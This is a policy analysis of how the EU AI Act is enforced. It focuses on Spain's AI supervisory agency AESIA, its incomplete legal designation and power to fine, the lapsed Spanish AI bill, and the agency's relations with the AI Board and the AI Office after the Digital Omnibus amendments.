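# AESIA in the enforcement of the EU AI Act: its place beside the AI Board, the AI Office and other national authorities

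## How the AI Act divides enforcement between the EU and its member states

AESIA (Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial) is Spain's supervisory agency for artificial intelligence, based in A Coruña. Spain founded it in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act and before any other member state had such a body. In June 2026, however, the Spanish parliament was still considering the bill that would complete AESIA's legal designation and its power to fine.

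The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It binds companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI in the EU. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, but it does not specify which national bodies enforce it. Each state has to designate an enforcer through a legal act of its own and write its own rules on penalties. Founding an agency, or announcing that an existing one will do the job, does not count as designation.

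### AI systems and general-purpose AI models

An AI system is a product or service that uses AI, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The legal definition is broad, covering any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

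A general-purpose AI model is a component that can do many kinds of task and that developers can build into many different systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives models from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series as examples.

The rules for AI systems depend on the risk. The Act bans some practices outright, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, sets transparency requirements for certain others (synthetic images must be marked, for example) and leaves the rest largely alone. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, biometrics and law enforcement. The second comes from the existing EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by these laws can also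 count as high-risk. Models have separate rules, which require extra evaluation and risk assessment for those that pose "systemic risk", for instance to democratic processes or public security.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The reason seems to be practical. A single model can end up in products all over the EU, so it would make little sense for 27 countries to examine it separately, whereas a hiring tool or a medical device is much closer to the goods that national inspectors already check. If a Spanish company builds a recruitment program on a model licensed from an unrelated developer, a Spanish authority supervises the program and the Commission supervises the model.

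As an exception, the European Commission now also has exclusive charge of most systems whose provider made the underlying model, and of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, according to the amended text on its *Article 75* page.

### The national authorities

A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are already on the market or in use. Authorities of this kind have long looked for unsafe machinery or toys under EU product law, and the AI Act extends that regime to AI. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

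A state may have several such authorities, and the Act guides the choice in some sectors. Financial supervisors should normally cover the AI systems of the financial institutions they already oversee, according to *The AI Act*, Zenner's (2024) list of member states' duties. For high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and justice, the state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions.

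A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that assess certain high-risk AI systems before sale, but does not examine the systems itself. An organisation becomes a "notified body" once the authority has approved it and informed the Commission and the other member states. Many systems do not need an outside assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, the requirement covers some biometric systems and AI in products whose own safety law already requires a third-party check.

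Under the Act, market surveillance and notifying authorities are together called "national competent authorities". One market surveillance authority in each member state is also the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states, so a company or foreign regulator knows whom to contact even in a country with a dozen sectoral authorities.

Article 77 also gives a role to public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies do not enforce the AI Act, but they can obtain documentation created or maintained under it when they need it to fulfil their mandate. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether a violation has occurred, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system.

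The way fundamental-rights bodies get the documents changed in July 2026; the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* page shows the old and new wording. Previously, a body could request the documentation and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it must send its request to that authority, which must obtain the material from the company if necessary. All 27 states had named their fundamental-rights bodies by June 2026, according to the Institute, but in a state without a designated market surveillance authority, those bodies have nobody to send an Article 77 request to. They can still use any powers other laws give them to question a company directly.

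### The bodies at EU level

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models and supports the application of the Act as a whole. It has no separate legal existence, and the Act's references to it mean the Commission. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act, places it inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy.

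The European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board) has one representative per member state. It advises, coordinates and gives market surveillance authorities a place to exchange expertise. It does not enforce the Act and cannot fine companies.

Two other groups provide advice. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts whom the Commission selects for their technical knowledge, supports the AI Office and, on request, national market surveillance authorities. The advisory forum brings together industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, and gives technical expertise to the Board and the Commission. For AI that the EU's own institutions use, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which already oversees how those institutions handle personal data, acts as the national authority.

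### What Article 70 requires of each state

Article 70 contains the main obligations on governments. According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, each state must have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, which can be new or existing bodies. It must also choose the single point of contact and tell the Commission which bodies hold which tasks. One body may hold more than one role, and Zenner points out that any kind of public entity can serve, including a competition authority or a cybersecurity agency.

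The authorities must use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. They must also have adequate money, equipment and staff, including enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Member states must review these needs every year.

However, the Article sets no minimum budget or headcount, so each government largely decides what is adequate. Outside oversight is limited. Every two years, starting on 2 August 2025, states must report on their authorities' resources to the Commission, which passes the information to the AI Board for discussion and possible recommendations. The workload is considerable. Zenner counted 88 national responsibilities in the original Act, 55 of them categories of enforcement activity.

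Member states had to designate their national authorities by 2 August 2025. This deadline follows from Article 113, which made the whole governance chapter applicable on that day. Article 70 sets that date only for publishing contact details and submitting the first report on resources. If a state misses the designation deadline, the Commission may open an infringement procedure, its usual way of pursuing governments that do not carry out EU law.

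### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed several of the Act's dates. The stages now run as follows.

| Date | What applies | Effect of the Digital Omnibus on the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the original prohibitions | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, national and EU governance, penalties (except the Commission's fines on model providers) | None |
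| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; start of enforcement | High-risk duties taken out of this stage |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026 | New stage |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test programme for companies) in operation in each state | One year later |
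| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III | Previously 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I | Previously 2 August 2027 |

The gap between the second and third rows exists because states had to have authorities and penalty rules in place by August 2025, but the chapter with the market surveillance powers applies only from the Act's general date of application, a year later. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the start of both national and European enforcement. From that day, enforcement covers the prohibitions, the transparency rules, AI literacy and general-purpose models. The original prohibitions had by then applied for eighteen months.

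The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies postponing the high-risk rules by the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" and the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to comply. Governments did not get the same relief, since the governance and penalty chapters still apply from 2 August 2025 under the amended Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

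A state that has not designated its authorities is therefore still late, and it cannot wait until December 2027 to do so. There have been rules for national authorities to enforce since August 2026, and the new bans added more on 2 December.

### The comparison with the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also relies on national authorities, and its record shapes much of the discussion about the AI Act. Under its "one-stop shop" for cross-border cases, a company active in several countries deals with one lead authority, normally that of the country where it has its main base. The lead authority has to cooperate with its counterparts elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* associates this mechanism with delays, bottlenecks and forum shopping, in which companies base themselves where they expect the most lenient regulator. *From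 Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) attributes inconsistent application of the GDPR to its dependence on decentralised national authorities.

The AI Act is more centralised than the GDPR for general-purpose models and less so for most AI systems. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. A recruitment program sold in every member state has no lead authority, and each national authority is responsible for its own market. Cross-border cases therefore don't pile up at one regulator, and companies have much less reason to choose a headquarters for its regulator. But no single authority has to pursue a cross-border case to its conclusion. Authorities must inform the Commission and each other of the measures they take, and they can propose joint investigations with the Commission, but how well this works will depend on how many of them are functioning.

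Marcelin reports a worry among researchers that enforcement of the AI Act could be uneven across the EU because it remains mostly decentralised. The legislators appear to share some of this worry, since the preamble to the Digital Omnibus mentions the risk of divergent interpretation and uneven application between member states.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, rates the Act's institutional resilience as adequate because, with so many bodies involved, others may compensate if one national authority fails. It also quotes the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung on "signs of serious strain" in the enforcement structure. The argument from redundancy has some force, because a provider that has to correct its product for one country may well correct it for all. But it holds only if most of the authorities exist, and in mid-June 2026 the Future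 of Life Institute counted only nine of 27 states that had designated both kinds of authority.

The Commission cannot fill the gap alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that even where the Commission is responsible for enforcement, it needs national authorities' help to take coercive measures on a member state's territory.

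## Spain's case: an agency founded before the law that empowers it

Spain started to build an AI authority while the AI Act was still a proposal. Its 2022 budget law, dated 28 December 2021, authorised the government to pursue the creation of a supervisory agency. A law on start-ups supplied the legal basis that Spain requires for a new state agency in December 2022, and the government chose A Coruña as the seat that same month. It approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023. According to the preamble to *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto*, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2023), the government used an urgent procedure because it wanted to prepare for the EU's obligations before they arrived.

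The statute therefore follows the draft Act, under which each member state would have chosen a "national supervisory authority" to oversee AI, coordinate other bodies, answer to the Commission and sit on the AI Board. The final Act has no such office. The statute describes AESIA in general terms as responsible for supervising AI systems and, where appropriate, imposing sanctions, but does not make it a market surveillance authority or a notifying authority.

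Much of AESIA's statute concerns tasks other than enforcement. The agency advises and trains companies and public bodies, and promotes test environments. Until the EU rules applied, it was also to run voluntary supervision through quality seals. The health ministry, the medicines agency and the labour inspectorate kept the powers they already had.

AESIA began work in June 2024, about ten months after the decree. In a review of its first year, AESIA (2025) reported around 30 staff, working in temporary premises lent by the city. It expected to have 55 in early 2026, still a small team for a body meant to supervise AI in hiring, education and critical infrastructure across the country. The agency changed director in December 2025. By September 2026 the director was Alberto Gago, who said in Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026) that AI is not out of control but needs more transparency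 to earn trust.

### What the agency has produced

The most concrete result came from the regulatory sandbox. Royal Decree 817/2023, of 8 November 2023, created a controlled environment in which companies could test their systems against the requirements of the proposed Act. Twelve high-risk systems took part. In December 2025, AESIA published 16 practical guides based on the lessons, covering matters such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation. The guides are not binding, but they gave companies guidance while the EU's technical standards were late.

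This sandbox does not meet Spain's obligation under the final Act. The Spanish AI bill would have repealed the 2023 decree and made AESIA responsible for the sandbox that the Act requires. It would also have let other authorities open their own sandboxes within their fields.

AESIA's remaining output is mostly outreach. In its first year it took part in more than a hundred events, counted over 12,000 "impacts" and opened a Citizen Mailbox for questions from people and companies. AESIA also reported that it was already monitoring possible banned systems on the Spanish market, but did not give the number of cases or any outcomes.

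The agency's outreach, which requires no power to fine, continued in 2026. In September it helped organise AI training for the state security forces, according to Código Cero's *AESIA e Delegación do Goberno impulsan a formación en IA* (2026). In November it took a workshop to the city of Lugo. La Voz de Galicia's *La Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial se acerca a Lugo* (2026) said the workshop would give residents basic explanations and a chance to raise their worries.

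### Whether AESIA can fine

As of 15 April 2026, the European Commission's list of contact points marked AESIA with an asterisk, meaning that the national decision to designate it still awaited final adoption.

The Spanish AI bill was meant to supply the legal basis for penalties that AESIA's statute lacks. The lower house of parliament, the Congreso de los Diputados, published it on 12 June 2026 as the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). According to its preamble, only a measure with the rank of a law can define offences, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law, so it cannot do this.

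El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (September 2026), by contrast, credits AESIA with full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. The claim is understandable because the Act's penalty chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025, €35 million is the Act's fixed ceiling for prohibited practices, and AESIA's statute includes sanctions among its functions.

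But that chapter depends on national penalty rules, which Spain has not written. The statute gives AESIA only those sanctioning functions that EU law assigns to it, and EU law assigns none to AESIA by name. On 1 August 2025, a day before the penalty chapter applied, AESIA itself wrote that it "will be designated" as market surveillance authority. The government would hardly have needed a bill in 2026 to confer the power if AESIA had gained it in August 2025. El Plural's claim is therefore wrong, or at best premature.

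AESIA mentioned no fines in the review of its first year, but that year ended before the penalty chapter applied. Any fine under the Act since then could be challenged in court for lack of a legal basis. Spain's constitution bars retroactive penalties, so a future law will probably not cover breaches that ended before it took effect.

### What happened to the bill

The government approved a first draft of the bill on 11 March 2025, but it did not reach Congress until June 2026. Congress sent it to the committee on economy, trade and digital transformation and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments.

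In early October Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called a snap election for 29 November. The decree dissolving parliament appeared on 6 October, according to LegalToday's *El BOE publica el Real Decreto de disolución de las Cortes* (2026). Caballero's overview for the public broadcaster RTVE, *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (2026), listed AI regulation among the measures that would not pass as a result. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals pending at the dissolution. The new parliament can debate them only if someone reintroduces them, and each must then go through the whole procedure from the start.

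As of early December 2026, the bill has lapsed. A government version must wait until a new government takes office, because Spanish law does not allow a caretaker government to present bills.

A successor bill could be easier to pass. The 2026 text was an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress, but only three of its provisions had that status, two on biometric identification by law enforcement and one on elections. The designation of authorities and most of the penalties were ordinary law. A new government could put those parts into a separate bill and pass them with a simple majority.

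The text remains the most detailed plan for enforcing the AI Act in Spain, and a new government may well start from it. It would need updating, because its clause on prohibited practices covers only the eight original prohibitions and so sets no fine for breaking the bans on intimate and child abuse material that took effect on 2 December.

### Who would supervise what

The bill would have divided market surveillance among many bodies, with AESIA as the largest single authority. Its drafters justified the division by citing the variety of AI systems and the expertise needed to check them.

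| Authority | Main areas under article 5 of the bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or school; high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services; AI in radio equipment; transparency duties |
| Spanish Data Protection Agency and its regional counterparts | Bans on scraping faces for recognition databases and on sorting people by sensitive traits through biometrics; most other biometric identification and categorisation; migration, asylum and border control |
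| General Council of the Judiciary | Bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on most real-time biometric identification by police; high-risk systems in law enforcement and the courts |
| Bank of Spain | Credit scoring by the financial institutions it supervises |
| CNMV, the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |

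The authorities that already inspect products such as medical devices or machinery would also have enforced the rules for AI in those products. The exception was radio equipment, which went to AESIA.

The bill also gave AESIA two reserve roles. Under one of them, if a product authority told AESIA that it lacked the technical, financial and human resources to supervise AI, AESIA would have taken over until that authority reported that it had them. This would have prevented some gaps in supervision, but it would also have made a small agency's workload unpredictable, since the other authority would have decided when to hand over the work and when to take it back.

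AESIA was also the default authority for anything the bill had not foreseen, including prohibitions that the EU might add later. The cabinet could then have chosen another body on a proposal from the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and AI. The new bans of December 2026 would have gone to AESIA by default, even though the bill set no fine for breaching them.

The Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence, a department of the same secretariat of state, would have been the notifying authority instead of AESIA. Spain's national accreditation body would have helped it. For products under existing safety laws, the current notifying authorities would have stayed in place.

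### Coordination and complaints

The bill would have made AESIA the single point of contact. It would have collected the other authorities' reports on resources, fines and prohibited practices and sent them to Brussels. AESIA would also have chaired a joint committee of all the market surveillance authorities, including the regional ones, and provided its secretariat.

The chair had little authority over the strongest members, because the committee's decisions would not have bound the judiciary's council or any independent administrative authority, such as the Data Protection Agency. For the other members, the committee was to promote common criteria by consensus. A separate rule was stronger. Before making a decision that could affect another authority's interests or powers, an authority had to ask the other for a report, due within ten working days.

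AESIA could also have given other authorities technical help under formal agreements and coordinated measures after serious incidents. Its inspectors would have had the status of public officers. The provider would have paid for any laboratory tests that revealed a breach.

For the public, the main change would have been a single complaint portal at AESIA, which would have had ten working days to pass each complaint to the competent authority. Spain's whistleblower law would have protected people who learned of breaches through their work.

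A job applicant who believed that a recruitment program had rejected her unfairly could have complained through the portal, as could a bank customer who believed that a program had scored his loan application unfairly. AESIA would have kept the applicant's case because it supervises AI in employment. It could have asked for information, inspected the system, ordered corrections, closed the case with reasons or opened penalty proceedings. If the employer had never told applicants that a high-risk system was helping to decide, the fine could have reached €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The labour inspectorate could have separately investigated any breach of employment law.

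The customer's complaint would have gone on to the Bank of Spain, which would have had the same options. If the securities regulator had supervised the lender, the complaint would have gone there instead. If neither supervises a lender, AESIA seems to be responsible for it under the default rule, although the bill does not mention this case.

Neither complainant would have become a party to the penalty proceedings, a status that gives access to the file under Spanish administrative law. Neither could rely on the high-risk rules before December 2027. Until then, they can turn to the Data Protection Agency if the problem is the use of their personal data.

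### The scale of fines

The bill's highest fines matched the Act's. A company could have been fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for failing to report a serious incident. The higher figure set the limit, although the lower one could have applied to small and medium-sized companies.

For most other breaches, the bill set lower maximum fines than the Act permits. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of the main high-risk and transparency duties. The bill classed most of these as "serious", with a limit of €7.5 million or 1%, and some as "minor", with a limit of €500,000 or 0.5%. A company that admitted responsibility and paid early could have halved its fine. Public bodies would have faced warnings and corrective orders but no fines, as the Act lets each state decide whether to fine them.

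A law along these lines would therefore give AESIA strong powers against banned systems and more modest ones against careless employers or software providers. AESIA could still order a system off the market if the system posed a serious or unacceptable risk and had caused a serious incident. For many companies, that would hurt more than the fine.

### Independence from the ministry

The Act requires national authorities to act independently, but AESIA's statute places it under the Ministry for Digital Transformation through the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and AI. Código Cero still described this link in September 2026. A secretary of state has also chaired the agency. The secretariat has a policy interest in the growth of Spanish AI, and AESIA lists the creation of "an ecosystem of Spanish AI companies" among its priorities.

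AESIA could therefore have to investigate companies its own ministry wants to promote, or systems used by other parts of the government, although this does not prove that ministers would interfere in a case.

The government answered with the bill's second additional provision, under which AESIA would be fully independent in its organisation and work. It would take no instructions from any public or private body when supervising, inspecting or imposing fines. Its leaders would be appointed through a transparent procedure for a set term and could be dismissed only on listed grounds. The agency would also have sufficient resources.

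The provision on AESIA's conversion only obliged the government to start the necessary legislation within six months, and set no date for finishing it. The preamble, however, said the conversion itself had to take place within that time. The provision also did not specify what kind of state body AESIA would become, referring only to an article of Spain's public sector law that lists several. AESIA could have imposed fines from the day after the law's publication, while still under the ministry.

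The drafters made one exception, delaying AESIA's supervision of AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, and of biometric systems used in democratic processes, until its new legal status took effect. The Act requires a special degree of independence from authorities in this area, as it does for policing, borders and the courts. By postponing the role, the government in effect accepted that AESIA in its present form did not meet that standard.

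In June 2026 ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill also worried the country's top data protection authority, which warned that society "must be vigilant". The preamble offers a partial defence, since it gives the most sensitive areas to bodies outside the ministry. The data protection authorities get borders and much of biometrics, and the judiciary's council gets the courts. For AESIA's own areas, which include hiring and education, the government offered only the later reform. The six-month period for starting that reform was to run from the law's entry into force, so it never began.

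## AESIA's dealings with the AI Board and the AI Office

Spain's missing law also affects AESIA's position at EU level. Joining the AI Board is easier for AESIA than working with the AI Office, because a government can send almost any public official to the Board. The AI Office works with national authorities on individual cases, and the procedures for this are written for states that have designated their authorities.

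### How the Board works

Under Article 65, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), each member state designates one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once. The representative must have the relevant competences and powers in their member state. The preamble allows anyone from a public entity to serve, so a government can send a ministry official instead of someone from the authority that enforces the Act. The government can also appoint an alternate, who may attend and vote in the representative's place.

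The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) give each member state one vote. The Board tries to decide by consensus, but any member can ask for a formal vote. A text then needs a simple majority of the members (14 states) to pass. In a written vote, silence counts as agreement.

A national representative chairs the Board. Hungary, Poland and Denmark took the first three turns, and the states were supposed to agree on a permanent method of choosing the chair by the end of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, reported that plans for an elected chair had stalled and that Cyprus would probably come next. Cyprus chaired the June 2026 meeting, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

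The AI Office has no vote on the Board, but it has considerable influence as the secretariat. It convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda with the chair, writes the minutes and chairs the subgroups. In March 2025, several members asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

The Board has an advisory role under Article 66. Its advice carries most weight on codes of practice, which companies can choose to follow to show compliance. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses whether a code is adequate. The Board has endorsed two codes so far, one for general-purpose models and one for marking AI-generated content. According to the European Commission, the Board had met ten times by 18 November 2026. Spain's seat lets it influence how authorities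 interpret the rules, but does not give it a say in decisions about individual companies.

### Who represents Spain

AESIA's statute follows the draft Act, so it does not answer this question. The final Act leaves the choice to the government.

The best evidence of AESIA's dealings with the AI Board is the European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the Board's first meeting, on 10 September 2024. Spain sent AESIA and its Permanent Representation, the country's diplomatic mission to the EU. Most other delegations came from ministries or digital agencies, and only Spain's included a dedicated AI supervisor. The list does not show which of the two Spanish bodies held the vote.

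The March 2025 minutes list participants only by country. Members agreed at that meeting that the minutes would record a member's position only on request. These records do not establish whether AESIA, the ministry or an official from the Permanent Representation holds Spain's seat today. The Board's rules require the Commission to publish members' names in its register of expert groups, so readers can check there who holds the seat.

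The ministry would be a plausible choice. Isdefe's *Aleida Alcaide Garcia*, an undated biography of the ministry's director-general for AI, lists developing and coordinating regulation among her duties. She is a former member of AESIA's governing board.

Successive secretaries of state for digitalisation and AI also proposed Ignasi Belda as AESIA's director in 2024 (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General*, 2024) and Alberto Gago as his successor (AESIA, 2025).

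For now, it may make little practical difference whether a ministry official or an AESIA official represents Spain on the AI Board. It would matter more if AESIA became independent, because its official could then raise problems that inspectors had found in Spanish companies' AI products, while a ministry official would speak for a government that wants to promote those companies.

The lapsed Spanish AI bill would have made AESIA the contact point for the AI Board, but that role alone would not have given the agency Spain's seat on the Board.

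### The subgroups

The Board does much of its detailed work in subgroups. Two are permanent, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. The market surveillance subgroup also serves as the Act's "administrative cooperation group", a forum that EU product law provides for national inspectors. In this role it can adopt recommendations independently.

This is probably the most useful group for AESIA, since an inspector with doubts about a recruitment program could find out there whether colleagues in other countries share them. However, the Board's rules reserve membership for authorities that states have designated or established under the Act. In a letter titled *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups* (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office sought one representative from each state's single point of contact.

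On a strict reading, AESIA would have no right to a place in the group. The AI Office has probably been more flexible. In April 2026 the European Commission listed contact points for only eight states. Three of these contact points, including AESIA, still awaited final designation, and a group of only the other five would have been of little use.

Spain's place in the notifying authorities' group would have gone to the ministry even under the bill.

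Other subgroups deal with general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes, technical standards, medical devices and the Board's own rules. Governments can generally choose whom to send. For a subgroup on transparency, the AI Office sought members from ministries, according to the European Commission's *Member States' nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (2025). AESIA would be an obvious choice for the sandbox group because of its experience with Spain's pilot, but the minutes do not show who attends for Spain.

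The ministry's figure of some 20 EU working groups for AESIA is therefore hard to check. Many of them could be subgroups of the Board, and related groups exist outside it, such as the medical device regulators' group on new technologies. Even if the figure is right, it does not show whether AESIA's staff speak for Spain in these groups or mainly follow the discussion. Twenty groups would also be a lot of work for such a small agency.

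### Working on cases with the AI Office

Articles 74 and 75 set out how national authorities and the AI Office cooperate on individual systems.

Under Article 74, a national authority or the Commission can propose a joint investigation. National authorities can conduct it with or without the Commission, and the AI Office helps to coordinate. The procedure covers categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 160*). For example, AESIA could propose an investigation into a type of exam-grading software that schools use in Spain and Portugal, but it could not oblige its Portuguese counterpart to take part. Authorities will probably rarely use this procedure until the high-risk rules start to apply.

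Article 75 deals with systems built on general-purpose models. Some of these systems are themselves general-purpose, such as an assistant that an employer can use to write letters or sort job applications. If a national authority has good reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, and customers can use it directly for at least one high-risk purpose, the authority must evaluate it with the AI Office and then inform the Board and the other national authorities. Since the Digital Omnibus, this duty mainly concerns assistants built on another company's model, because the AI Office now supervises most of the others alone.

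Article 75 also covers cases where an authority cannot get information about a model. A Spanish company that licenses a foreign model may know little about how the developer trained it, and AESIA does not supervise the developer. If AESIA could not finish investigating a high-risk system for this reason, it could ask the AI Office for assistance, according to the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but it would first have to make all appropriate efforts to obtain the information itself. The AI Office can then enforce access to the information, and has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

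### What the Digital Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also made the model. The Digital Omnibus made the Office's competence exclusive and extended it to systems whose model was made by another company in the same group, and to systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

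In March 2026, Marcelin described only the Commission's proposal. The adopted text leaves several areas to national authorities, most of which already have specialised supervisors. The table shows the division and the Spanish authority that the lapsed bill would have made responsible.

| AI system | Who supervises the provider | Spanish authority under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Built on the provider's own model, or one from the same group | AI Office, apart from the exceptions below | None |
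| Exception: related to a product under the Annex I safety laws | National authority | The product's existing authority, or AESIA for radio equipment |
| Exception: high-risk use in critical infrastructure | National authority | AESIA |
| Exception: high-risk use in the administration of justice | National authority | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Exception: some systems provided by financial institutions | National authority | The financial supervisor |
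| Part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | None |
| Built on an unrelated company's model, outside such platforms | National authority | Depends on the use, often AESIA |

A further exception covers some systems that police and border authorities provide. None of the exceptions applies to systems in very large platforms or search engines.

The transfer covers providers, and users only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If an unrelated Spanish employer uses a model developer's assistant to reject job applicants, a national authority still supervises the employer's conduct.

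In its own cases, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can demand information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments from a company and impose fines, which go to the EU budget. To force a company to cooperate, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

National authorities must assist the AI Office with inspections on their territory and can carry out investigations there on its behalf. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market or withdraws it. It can also appoint national experts to its investigations if their authority agrees, so AESIA's staff could take part in cases that AESIA cannot open.

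### One complaint, two chatbots

Suppose a woman in Seville complains to AESIA that a chatbot turned her photograph into a realistic nude image. The Act's new ban covers systems intended to generate such images. It also covers systems that do so foreseeably and reproducibly if their providers have not taken reasonable safety measures.

If the company behind a chatbot also made the underlying model, only the AI Office can investigate that company under the Act. A national authority with well-founded suspicions can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules the company may have broken. The AI Office has up to four months to announce whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome.

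AESIA's incomplete designation is an obstacle even here, because the procedure refers to a market surveillance authority and a designated contact point. The AI Office might still accept a request from AESIA, and it can act on its own initiative if AESIA only passes on the facts. The woman can also complain to the AI Office directly.

If the image instead came from a chatbot that a Spanish firm built on the same model, under licence from the unrelated developer, the case would belong to a national authority because the firm is the chatbot's provider. Under the bill, it would have gone to AESIA, which could have examined the firm's safeguards, including its content filters and its response to reports of misuse.

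The AI Office would remain responsible for the model. If AESIA suspected that the model was part of the problem, it could alert the AI Office, but it might not be able to use the formal procedure for obtaining information about the model. That procedure covers only investigations of high-risk systems, and an image-making chatbot is not normally high-risk. If the firm sold a recruitment program instead, AESIA could use the procedure from December 2027.

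As of early December 2026, the woman has better prospects against the model developer than against the Spanish firm. The AI Office can fine the developer, but no Spanish authority has a secure legal basis for fining the firm under the Act, and the AI Office cannot take over the case against the firm. She could still go to the Data Protection Agency, since her photograph is personal data.

### For and against centralising these cases

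The main argument for the transfer is that 27 authorities examining the same chatbot separately could reach different conclusions about its safeguards. The AI Office also already supervises the models, and a developer's chatbot is hard to judge without understanding the model behind it. The preamble from the European Parliament and Council cites "coherence, clarity and effectiveness", along with the reach of these systems.

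At the March 2025 Board meeting, members reported a lack of resources and difficulty finding technical specialists. A small agency such as AESIA would struggle to test a leading developer's product on its own.

The argument against this arrangement is that it moves the decision further from the people affected. A complainant in Spain may wait four months to learn whether the AI Office will act on AESIA's request. Information about harm can also reach the affected country indirectly. Providers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland, the AI Office informs Ireland, even if the incident happened in Spain.

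National authorities also lose the ability to step in, so AESIA cannot open its own case against the provider if the AI Office refuses a request or takes too long. This could create a bottleneck like the one under the GDPR. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but it sets no minimum and leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

The case for centralising enforcement seems stronger for chatbots made by the model's own developer. The AI Office needs to understand the models anyway, and AESIA has lost powers that it could not yet have used with confidence. But the Office is now the only enforcer for some of the most widely used AI products, so a staff shortage there would affect complainants in every member state.

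### Documented cooperation so far

There is little public record of cooperation between AESIA and the AI Office. AESIA attended the Board's first meeting and is on the Commission's list of contact points, which shows institutional contact, but neither involves joint work on a case.

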